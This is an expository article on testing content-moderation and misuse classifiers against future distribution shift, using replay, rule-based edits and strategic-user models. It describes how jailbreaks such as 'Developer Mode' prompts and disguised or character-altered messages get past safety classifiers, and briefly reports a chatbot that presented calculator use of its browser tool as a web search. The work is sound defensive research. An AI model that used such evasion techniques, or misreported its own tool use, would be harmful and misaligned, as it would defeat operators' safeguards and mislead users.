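# Testing content moderation and misuse classifiers on simulated future inputs

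## Why past data is not enough to test a classifier

Newspapers with comment sections, social networks and companies that offer chatbots all receive more text than their staff can read, so they screen it first with software. A content moderation classifier is a model that checks whether a message or conversation breaks a policy, such as a ban on threats or racist abuse. A misuse classifier does the same for requests to an AI system, where the policy might forbid help with malware or weapons. Some operators block the text that a classifier flags, while others pass it to a human moderator.

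Developers normally test content moderation and misuse classifiers on past data (messages that users have already sent and people have already labelled), but the classifiers have to work on messages that users send later. One proposed remedy is a simulator, a procedure that generates inputs as users might send them under stated conditions, so that developers can measure the classifier's errors on those inputs. Simulation is less direct than testing on past data and has problems of its own, so the case for it depends on how misleading the results from past data can be.

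### Scores, thresholds and error rates

For each input x the classifier computes a score s(x), a number that is higher the more the input looks like a violation. The operator chooses a threshold t, and the classifier flags x whenever s(x) ≥ t. Write y = 1 if the input really violates the policy and y = 0 if it is harmless. Three quantities then describe the situation:

- The miss rate is P(s(x) < t | y = 1), the share of violating inputs that the classifier lets through (the false negative rate).
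- The false alarm rate is P(s(x) ≥ t | y = 0), the share of harmless inputs that it flags (the false positive rate).
- The prevalence is P(y = 1), the share of all inputs that violate the policy.

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through, so neither error rate means much without the other. Researchers often set the threshold to give a low false alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and report the miss rate at that threshold.

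Violations can be very rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, and reports that 0.04% of the user prompts sampled involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. In a million prompts with self-harm at that rate, a classifier that misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch 380 of the 400 violations but also flag about 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than 4 in 100 flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts and still missed 5% of violations, about 27 in 100 flags would be correct.

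Testing is also hard because some violations are rare. In one experiment, Markov and colleagues drew about 2,000 random samples of real traffic in each of three rounds, and 0.09% of them concerned self-harm. That is around five examples, far too few to estimate a miss rate. To find more, they used the current classifier to select likely or uncertain cases for labelling, which raised the yield of self-harm examples about twentyfold. This works well for training but is flawed for testing, because the violations that the classifier confidently scores low, which are the misses one would most like to count, appear only in the random part of the sample.

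### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference in inputs or labels between the data a classifier was built on and the data it is used on. It is formally defined using the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each combination of input and label. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), a study of newspaper comments, says drift has occurred between times t0 and t1 if p_t0(x, y) ≠ p_t1(x, y) for some x. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), the change can be in the inputs, p(x), or in the rule that links an input to its label, p(y | x). A change in prevalence, p(y), is useful to treat separately, although the paper counts it among changes in the inputs.

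When the inputs change, people write different things, but the correct label for any given text stays the same. A comment that blames an ethnic group for the coronavirus breaks the same rule against racist content as older racist comments, but it uses words that no comment from 2018 contained. The classifier may give it a low score simply because those words are new.

Prevalence changes if, for example, an organised harassment campaign triples the share of abusive comments, even though each one resembles the previous month's abuse. The miss rate and the false alarm rate stay the same, but the number of missed abusive comments triples and the moderators' queue changes considerably.

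Moderation rules can change when a new hate speech law comes into force or when a newspaper's management decides to tolerate more, as Justen and colleagues mention. Even if the policy stays the same, a harmless sentence can become abusive within a few years because the meaning of a word changes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", an English word for ham that became a political insult.

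These changes make old test data less useful by different amounts. An operator who expects a new prevalence can keep the old error rates and recalculate the results. If the policy changes, people can relabel the old messages under the new rule. Reweighting and relabeling don't help with inputs that nobody has sent yet, because the old data doesn't contain them, but a simulator can generate possible examples.

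### Measured drift

An early study by Justen and colleagues shows that splitting a dataset at random can overstate how well a classifier will do on future comments. They had 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, of which professional moderators had rejected 16,850, roughly one in fifteen. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year only and another on an equally large sample from the whole period, then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. The second classifier imitates the usual random split, in which training and test data come from the same months. It had an F1 score of 0.632, against 0.590 for the classifier trained only on the first year. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught; 1 is perfect.) The gap was 0.038 in November 2019 and 0.099 in June 2020.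 The pandemic began between those months, and the word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments of January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in those of March and April.

These were simple classifiers that worked from word counts. Large language models are trained on much more text, but their scores can fall over time too. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 of them on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022, and for most, the F1 score on hateful posts fell over the period. The score for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 0.76 to 0.60, even though its training data extended beyond 2022. Most of this fall is probably due to a change in the mix of posts, because F1 depends on the share of posts that are hateful. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, recognised no hateful posts in any year, yet its F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it labelled every post harmless, the share of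 hateful posts must have dropped from about half to about 30%. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply a miss rate of about 19% in both years and a false alarm rate that rose from roughly 31% to 36%, so its performance did get somewhat worse. The German comparison doesn't have this problem because both classifiers were tested on the same comments.

The fullest evidence on chatbot misuse comes from *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies reusable jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A user takes a known text, such as one telling the chatbot to act as if in "Developer Mode", and pastes a harmful request into it. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. The benign queries come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About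 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, after much relabelling by hand.

The other 3,000 were built from jailbreaks on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The Internet Archive had kept 188 snapshots of the site from the period. Nobody had recorded how often people used each jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues used votes as a proxy. They estimated the net votes v_i (upvotes minus downvotes) of each of 76 jailbreaks for each day, then drew ten jailbreaks per day under a model with two kinds of user. A novice picks a jailbreak with probability proportional to v_i, because popular ones are easy to find. An experienced user follows trends and picks with probability proportional to dv_i/dt, the rate at which net votes are rising. Negative values count as zero, and each draw is equally likely to come from either kind of user. Piet and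 colleagues then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

Most of the attacks in this dataset thus already come from a small simulator. The jailbreak texts are real, but their frequencies follow from an assumed half-and-half split between two simplified users. Each jailbreak also enters the data only on the day it gained the most votes, which probably makes its arrival look more abrupt than it was. The finding that jailbreaks changed during 2023 still holds, but the exact speed of the change is uncertain.

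Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters as a detector, using data from the first month, and did not update it afterward. Over the following nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. An operator who relied on the early test would have expected 2 in 1,000 jailbreaks to get through, but by the end 55 in 1,000 did.

The same paper describes a fix that needs little human labeling. Each week, the existing detector labels all the new inputs, and the developers train a new detector on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. Averaged over the whole test period, this cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a 0.1% false alarm rate, with no human labels after the first month. Retraining every week on correct human labels did no better. Piet and colleagues suggest that reusable jailbreaks change slowly,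 so next week's attacks resemble this week's closely enough for the detector to label them correctly.

The method works poorly when that resemblance is weaker or there is less initial data. With one week of initial data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% with human labels, and if it was retrained only monthly it missed 4.4%, practically the same as never retraining (4.5%). The detector did far worse on AutoDAN and GCG, two attacks of a different type in which a program writes the jailbreak text. It caught 10% and 14%, respectively, of the prompts that drew a harmful answer.

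The 5.5% figure comes from a fairly easy setting for a detector. Piet and colleagues restricted the benchmark to human-written, single-message jailbreaks that work for many different requests. They assumed that p(y | x) stays fixed, meaning that a text's label never changes. They also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to get around it. This last assumption is the most doubtful for a deployed system, since a user whose message gets blocked has a clear reason to reword it.

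All of this data is from 2023 or earlier, but newer systems have the same problem. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026 to screen the inputs and outputs of its customers' chatbots. Between April and June, the company counted 15 new threats that it needed to cover. One was requests that facilitate gambling, a category of harm absent from the training data. The classifier caught only 42.58% of these. Another was a new style, role-play framing, where the classifier caught 97.38% of the harmful inputs but also flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones. These are the vendor's own figures on threats chosen because they had caused failures, so they don't measure average performance. They do show that new inputs can raise either error rate, and that an operator who checks only for missed harmful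 inputs would overlook a rise in false positives.

### How a simulated test differs from the alternatives

The standard test uses a held-out set, which is collected data that the developers keep out of training. It measures how well the classifier handles inputs similar to its training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much that similarity can matter, even without any passage of time. Fomin trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets and measured AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. AUC was 0.997 on held-out examples from datasets used in training, but fell to 0.912 when he withheld a whole dataset at a time. The detectors had partly learned to recognise the dataset. Splitting data by date instead of at random is an improvement, but it still tests the classifier only on inputs that somebody has already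 sent.

In a red-team exercise, testers try to make the classifier fail. Markov and colleagues used one to look for weaknesses outside their test data. They found, for example, that the "#" character alone raised the hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. Such findings are valuable, and a simulator might have missed them. But testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so the share that the classifier gets wrong can't be used to estimate its miss rate in ordinary traffic.

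Monitoring after release has the advantage of real users, but it can catch errors only after they happen. Ming and colleagues write that gaps in coverage surface mainly through customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting past the classifier. Sangfor's system usually produced an updated classifier within 16 to 24 hours of staff confirming a threat, but that doesn't include the time before anyone noticed the misses.

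A simulated test takes place before release and can include inputs that appear in no record. Because the simulator generates inputs at stated frequencies, the test produces an error rate under stated conditions as well as a list of failures. That rate is a prediction that can be proved wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), an OpenAI paper that replays old conversations to a new model, makes this point about its own method, noting that developers can announce the rates they expect and compare them with what users encounter. But every such rate depends on the simulator's assumptions about what users will do, starting with the choice of which changes in their behaviour to simulate.

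## Specifying the future behaviour to be simulated

Whoever builds the simulator has to specify which parts of users' behaviour change, by how much, and which stay the same, because a prediction like "users may behave differently next year" is too vague to simulate. The first step is to split the process that produces an input into components and state a value for each.

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) provides a formal basis for this. Take the variables X₁, …, Xₙ that describe an input, and write PAⱼ for the variables that directly influence Xⱼ. The joint distribution is then a product:

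P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ⱼ P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)

Each factor is a mechanism, and often one changes while the others stay the same. For a chatbot, the factors roughly follow the order of events. A mix of people uses the service. Each person wants something, picks a topic and a language, and words a message. If the service blocks the message, the person may reword it, give up or leave. The policy determines whether the text counts as a violation. Prevalence is also on the list because the operator needs to know it, but it follows from who uses the service and what they want, so a simulator that sets all three independently can contradict itself.

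The split matters because different causes can look the same in the data. Suppose an operator notices more role-play. Hobby writers may have joined the service, in which case the main danger is false alarms. Or people may have started to disguise harmful requests as fiction after being blocked, in which case the main danger is misses. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares a model's inputs can produce the same shift. A test that reproduces the shift therefore also has to reproduce the right mechanism. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) likewise concludes that nobody can attribute a drop in performance to a cause without first specifying how the mechanisms can change.

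Random noise is a poor substitute for a specific change in the inputs. In medical imaging, developers often test a model by altering the brightness or contrast of its images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tests can overestimate robustness, and instead changes a named attribute, such as the type of scanner, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. For text, the equivalent of a brightness test would be adding random typos, which reveals little about how a filter would handle users who are trying to get past it.

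### A component table for one service

For each component, the developer should record where its values come from. A component is fixed by construction if the developer sets it, replayed if the simulator reuses recorded values, and fitted if the developer estimated its form or numbers from recorded data. Any language model that plays the user counts as fitted. A component is assumed if it rests on somebody's judgement alone. The developer should also record the fitting range (the conditions that the data cover) and the value that the scenario needs.

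The table below specifies the future behaviour to be simulated for an invented chatbot service. The service's operator plans to enforce its policy much more strictly from March 2027, when there will also be an election.

| Component | Source in the simulator | Range of the data | Value the scenario needs | Responds to the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of users | Replayed from account records | April–September 2026 | Same mix | Possibly: blocked users may leave |
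| What users want | Replayed from labelled conversations | April–September 2026 | Same aims | Possibly: some may give up |
| Topic and language | Assumed: staff estimate of the share of political messages | 3–5% | 12% | No |
| Wording | Fitted: language model trained on recorded messages | Messages up to September 2026 | Messages of March 2027 | Little: new slang arrives anyway |
| Reaction to being blocked | Fitted: disguised share as a function of enforcement | Enforcement of 0.1–0.3 | Enforcement of 0.9 | Yes |
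| Prevalence | Fixed by construction: half of the test inputs are harmful | None needed | 1%, by reweighting | Possibly |
| Policy that sets the label | Fixed by construction: the new written rules | None needed | The new rules | No |

The rows to worry about are those whose third and fourth columns differ. The topic row is the easiest to handle because the developer can run the simulator with 8%, 12% and 20% political messages and see whether the result changes. The wording row requires a forecast six months ahead, which may be acceptable if wording changes as slowly as the jailbreaks Piet and colleagues studied. The reaction row requires a value far outside anything on record.

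Even the replayed components in such a table depend on an unstated assumption. The recorded users were all subject to the old enforcement, so replaying the same mix of users assumes that stricter enforcement will drive nobody away. This assumption is a choice about the simulator's structure, meaning which parts exist and which parts influence which. *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model proposes the structure and recorded data determine the parameter values. The paper points out that the resulting uncertainty estimates hold only for the structure chosen. If the structure has no link between blocking and leaving, fitting the simulator to data will not reveal one.

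### The running example

The reaction row will serve as a running example, with invented numbers throughout. Harmful requests are either plain or disguised. A plain request asks directly, while a disguised one wraps the same request in, say, a story or a code. Let s be the disguised share of all harmful requests (the classifier's score, s(x), always carries its input). Let e, for enforcement, be the share of plain requests that the service blocks. As e rises, plain requests work less often and more users disguise theirs. The operator has already tightened its policy in steps and measured both quantities at three levels:

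| Enforcement e | Disguised share s |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |

The planned policy would bring e to 0.9. The distance from 0.3 to 0.9 is three times the width of the observed range, and the main unknown is the value of s when e is 0.9.

Auditors measure e by sampling plain requests and counting how many the service blocks by any means, so e reflects how strict the service is with its users. The classifier under test has its own miss rates on plain and disguised requests, which the example sets independently of e. In a real service they would interact, because a classifier that catches more plain requests raises e. Keeping them separate lets readers trace an error in one without recalculating the other.

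### Users who respond to the classifier

An election or a new slang word will appear regardless of what the operator does, so the same forecast of it can be used to test every classifier being compared. The share of harmful inputs that users disguise to avoid detection depends on what the operator deploys, so each candidate classifier, or even each threshold, may need its own forecast.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this dependence as a game with two moves. First the operator publishes a classifier f, where f(x) = 1 means that it accepts the input and f(x) = −1 that it rejects it. Then the user, who knows f, may replace x with another input x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The user's best response is

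Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [f(x′) − c(x, x′)].

A rejected user gains 2 by being accepted, so if leaving the input alone is free, they change it only when some x′ that would be accepted costs less than 2. The operator wants to maximise P(h(x) = f(Δ(x))), the probability that the classifier f gives the submitted input Δ(x) the correct label of the original input, h(x).

The cost function keeps the model from predicting that everybody evades everything. A spammer can easily change many features of a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of sending it. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A classifier designed around such a cost function outperformed a standard one, even when the cost function was partly wrong and the spammers did little gaming.

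The same reasoning can explain why users in the running example disguise their requests. Suppose that getting a harmful request through is worth b to a user, that disguising it takes effort c, measured in the same units, and that a disguise always works. If a plain request is blocked with probability e, disguising it adds e · b to the expected gain, so the user does it if c/b < e. If each user sends one request, the three observations imply that c/b is below 0.1 for about 5% of these users, below 0.2 for 10% and below 0.3 for 15%. For the other 85%, we know only that the ratio is at least 0.3.

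The game assumes that the operator knows the users' costs and that the users know the classifier. Both assumptions fit a chatbot badly. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the operator doesn't know the costs and learns from how a sequence of users responds. This requires deployment, so it comes too late for a test before release. Users also rarely see a classifier's parameters. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider it more realistic that users react to a few simple statistics of the classifier's behaviour. The enforcement index e is one such statistic.

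Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, cover any response to a model, whether or not users are gaming it. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying it. The function D(·) is called the distribution map. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on a labelled input z = (x, y), for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the performative risk is

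PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, once as the classifier under evaluation and once as the cause of the data. A test on past data evaluates a new classifier θ′ on inputs that arrived under an old one, θ. Perdomo and colleagues write this quantity as

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The operator needs DPR(θ′, θ′) instead. If nothing else changes, the difference between DPR(θ, θ′) and DPR(θ′, θ′) is the error in the past-data test from ignoring how users respond.

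To simulate D(θ), Perdomo and colleagues draw a recorded pair (x, y), compute the user's best response to the classifier, and output the changed input with its original label. They do this for loan applicants who can alter some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Each alterable feature changes in proportion to the classifier's weight on it. Keeping the original label is reasonable when a user disguises a request, because it still asks for the same harmful thing, but not when the user weakens the request until it is harmless.

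D(θ), the data distribution produced by deploying model θ, depends only on the model. Deploying the same model at two different times must therefore produce the same data. A simulator in effect needs D(θ, a), where a stands for conditions outside the operator's control, such as an election or new slang.

Much of the theory concerns repeated retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and a small change in θ causes only a small change in D(θ). In their loan simulation, retraining diverged when applicants responded too strongly. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) allows any distribution map, even one with sudden jumps. An operator can use these results to adjust the classifier after release, but not to predict D(θ) beforehand.

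The map can also take forms other than best response. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model in which rejected loan applicants copy feature values from randomly chosen other people. This seems closer to chatbot users who paste in a known jailbreak than to users who optimise their own wording. In another model, deployment changes only the proportions of different groups, as it would if blocked users left the service. The standard map gives the distribution after everyone has finished adapting, which might take hours for drivers with a navigation system and years for loan applicants. In a variant, each new distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model. A simulation of the first month after release needs this kind of map.

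Nearly all of this rests on assumption. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that recorded a distribution map from real deployments. To record one, an operator would have to release several models and wait for people to react to each, which can be very expensive or even unethical. The three measurements of s in the running example are a small piece of such a map, and most operators will probably have less.

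### Choosing the scenarios

van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, describe simulation as recorded data plus stated shift parameters, and count the choice of meaningful shifts among its main challenges. There are several ways to make that choice, and they suit different components.

Extending a measured trend works best where the record is long and the change is steady, as may be the case for the share of messages in each language. This method can't predict sudden changes. For example, the German newspaper comments of 2019 contained no sign of the pandemic vocabulary that appeared the following spring.

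The conditions that matter most are often the rarest in the data, but expert judgement can fill such gaps. Holt and colleagues note that experts can propose plausible causal links without supplying exact numbers. Similarly, policy staff in moderation could say which components a stricter policy would affect. The numbers could then come from data where available and otherwise from a deliberately wide range.

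Sometimes the operator already knows that a particular event is coming. The developer can then identify which components to vary, but usually not their new values. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would stop buying. It built its model in September 2013 using customers from January to September 2012, because it took a year to see who had left. In October 2012 the company had launched its first "buy one, get two free" offer, after years in which no discount exceeded 20%. The model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.676 on customers who arrived after the launch. The mix of customers had changed, and large discounts sent by email, previously associated with leaving, were now associated with staying. The company knew the date of the promotion before it built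 the model, so it could have written a scenario for it, but data from customers who had never seen such an offer could hardly have shown that the effect of discounts would reverse.

All three approaches start from a forecast. One can also start from the classifier and search for the smallest change that breaks it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as

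I(P) = inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ τ },

where P is the recorded distribution, Q a shifted one, R the cost of errors and τ the worst average cost that the operator would accept. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P. The advantage is that an operator can usually name a tolerable error rate more easily than a plausible amount of shift. The paper also shows why stability is worth measuring: two models of healthcare use, trained on data from 2015, performed almost identically that year and then diverged sharply in later years.

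Applied naively to a moderation classifier, though, the search is empty. The worst-case Q gives each input a weight proportional to exp(λR), with λ > 0. If R is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, raising a miss rate from 5% to 20% just means giving the missed inputs four times their old weight. Any two classifiers that miss 5% then have the same stability. The search becomes informative when R is the average error for given values of a few named variables, which the paper also allows. In the running example the natural variable is the kind of request. With miss rates m_p on plain requests and m_d on disguised ones, the overall miss rate reaches the limit τ when

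s = (τ − m_p) / (m_d − m_p),

provided that m_d is larger than m_p. The operator can then ask whether so large a disguised share is believable, without having to forecast s exactly.

This search only reweights recorded inputs, because KL(Q‖P) is infinite if Q contains anything that P does not. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a different distance that also permits altered inputs. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) shifts one named variable, such as the debt-to-income ratio of loan applicants, and caps the total change to keep the scenario plausible. Both methods find weak points, but neither gives the probability that users will ever send such inputs, so a search works better as a supplement to the other approaches than as a replacement for them.

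### Measuring the size of a simulated shift

Once a scenario exists, it helps to know how far it departs from the past. Duan and colleagues recommend a measure called the proxy A-distance. The developer mixes old and new inputs, trains a simple classifier to tell them apart, and measures its error rate, err, on examples kept out of training. The distance is

d = 2(1 − 2 · err).

If the two sets are indistinguishable, err is about 0.5 and d is about 0. If the classifier separates them perfectly, d is 2. The developer can simulate increasingly strong shifts, plot the tested model's performance against d, and look for a point where performance drops abruptly.

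The distance d depends heavily on which inputs are compared. Suppose the share of harmful requests that are disguised rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and disguised requests are easy to recognise. The best possible rule for telling new harmful requests from old ones labels every disguised request new and every plain one old. It errs 45% of the time, so d = 0.2. If harmful requests make up 1% of all traffic and the harmless messages stay the same, d over all traffic is only 0.002, which sampling noise would hide completely even though the number of disguised requests has tripled. Developers should therefore compute d separately for harmful and harmless inputs.

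Changes in the rules need separate treatment because a classifier given only the texts can't detect that their labels have changed. This is a problem for Duan and colleagues' suggestion to use d for simulated label changes too.

A large d can also be an artefact. If the old inputs are real and the new ones come from a language model, the classifier may only be recognising the language model's style, much as Fomin's detectors partly learned to recognise the dataset. A fairer comparison uses two generated sets, one made under the old conditions and one under the scenario.

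## Generating the test inputs

Once a scenario gives a value for every component, the developer needs messages that fit it. The developer can reuse messages from the service's own logs unchanged, edit them, fit a statistical model to them, or have a language model write new ones. Methods that depart further from the logs can produce more kinds of future behaviour, but there is less evidence that anyone will behave that way.

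### Replaying recorded conversations

Replay gives a new system the messages that users wrote to an earlier one. OpenAI has tested this on a large scale, under the name Deployment Simulation, to predict how often a new chatbot model will misbehave. As *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains, the developers take a random sample of user messages from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, which is called the prefix. The new model then writes the next reply. Another language model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the developers run the same grader on real traffic to see how close the forecast was.

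OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful output and lying about tool use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, too high or too low, which is the error from predicting 15 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate is 10. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

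An operator may care more about whether a problem will grow or shrink. To test this, the researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on kinds of banned content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six errors from Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where it predicted no change because none of the models gave an unsafe reply to its prompts. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

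For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a cruder baseline that was harder to beat, which assumed that every rate would stay where it had been under the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. An operator can't use this pattern to choose between the two methods, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

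These results are about chatbots and apply only partly to classifiers. If a classifier reads only user messages, replaying old messages is the same as an ordinary test on past data. If it also reads the chatbot's replies, replay does provide new inputs, because a new chatbot model will write different replies. Even then, the user messages come from past conversations. Deployment Simulation also stops after one new reply, so it never produces the message in which a blocked user tries again. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they were measuring the chatbot's behavior, which probably depends less on the user's next message than a misuse classifier's miss rate does.

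The study gives some idea of how much old conversations worsen a forecast. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the live system. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. This should reassure an operator replacing one chatbot with a similar one. But nothing in those months pushed users to change their behaviour as a much stricter policy would, and the researchers warn against reading the results as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

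New user behaviour therefore has to be added to the replay. The developer can easily change the mix of messages by giving some of them more weight. In the invented service, suppose political messages made up 4% of the logs and the scenario needs 12%. Each political message then counts three times and every other message about 0.92 times. However, a few messages can then strongly affect the result. If the logs contain 200 harmful requests and 8 of them are political, those 8 now make up 12% of the weight in the miss rate. One more miss among them raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 before. Reweighting also leaves the text unchanged, so harmful requests are still disguised in the ways users disguised them in 2026.

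Replay needs a lot of traffic as well. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and missed violations can be nearly that rare. If hateful threats make up 0.017% of prompts, as in the traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled, and a classifier misses 5% of them, about one prompt in 118,000 is a missed threat. A million replayed prompts would contain eight or nine. Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. The researchers had about 700,000 replies and assumed that their audit would reveal any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs about once in 35,000 replies has a 99.5% chance of appearing that often.

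Outside researchers have no access to a company's logs, so the OpenAI team repeated the test with WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Old messages could also bring out new faults. In Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, WildChat prompts triggered the calculator behaviour in GPT-5.1 about as often as real traffic had.

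The WildChat forecasts were worst for behaviour tied to longer tasks with tools. Across five models, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected to such tasks than for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Messages two or three years old were therefore a rough guide to current ordinary chat, but a poor guide to longer tasks with tools, because people had barely begun using chatbots for those tasks when they wrote the messages.

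Tools also make replay itself harder. The files and websites from the original conversation may have changed, and the new model may request something the old one never did. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools. This model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulating model had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Testing a misuse classifier that monitors agents would need a similar setup.

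### Editing recorded messages by rule

Unlike replay, rule-based edits change the wording of the inputs. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique in which the tester alters an input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks that the output stays the same. If an edit preserves the meaning of an abusive message, the edited message is also abusive and the moderation software should still flag it, so the tester can reuse the original's label.

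To find edits that people really make, Wang and colleagues had three annotators read 2,000 messages from English and Chinese platforms. The annotators judged that 1,476 were toxic and that 121 of those had been deliberately altered to get past a filter. The researchers derived eleven types of edit from these 121 messages. Some replace characters with similar-looking ones, some replace words with similar-sounding ones or translations, and one surrounds the message with harmless text. A program applied the edits to words typical of toxic messages. Two annotators then rated 1,100 edited messages, which averaged 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism.

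The main test used only messages that a product had flagged before editing and counted how many got through afterward. Depending on the type of edit, 19.4% to 83.9% of abusive messages got past Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Inserting stray punctuation got 57.1% of abusive messages past Google's product and none past Baidu's, probably because Baidu's software removes unusual characters first. The products have changed since 2023, but the spread shows that developers can't rely on a single miss rate for all edited messages.

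These shares are also easy to mistake for overall miss rates. Let m be the miss rate on unedited violations, q the share of normally caught violations that get through after editing, and a the share of violations that users edit. If an edit never helps the classifier, the overall miss rate is

m + a(1 − m)q.

The annotators' counts give a ≈ 0.08. With m = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the overall miss rate would be about 9%. If half of all violations were edited (a = 0.5), it would be about 29%. Metamorphic testing measures q, but the future value of a has to come from another source.

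The edits also lose their value as a test once developers have trained on them. When Wang and colleagues retrained an abuse classifier on edited messages, the share that got through fell to between 0 and 5.9%, depending on the edit. This helps, but it covers only tricks that people had already used when the annotators read their messages, and a user whom the retrained classifier blocks may well come up with another.

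### Fitting a generator to the records

A generator fitted to the recorded data can produce as many examples as needed from any part of the data's distribution. This helps when reweighting would make the result depend on a handful of messages. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of this kind, called 3S Testing, for tabular data such as medical or financial records.

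The developer first divides the variables in each record into X_c, whose distribution is to change, and X_r, the rest. A generator trained on the test data learns p(X_r | X_c), the distribution of the rest given the chosen variables. The developer then draws values of X_c from a new distribution pˢ(X_c) and has the generator fill in the rest, so that the artificial records follow

p(X_r | X_c) · pˢ(X_c).

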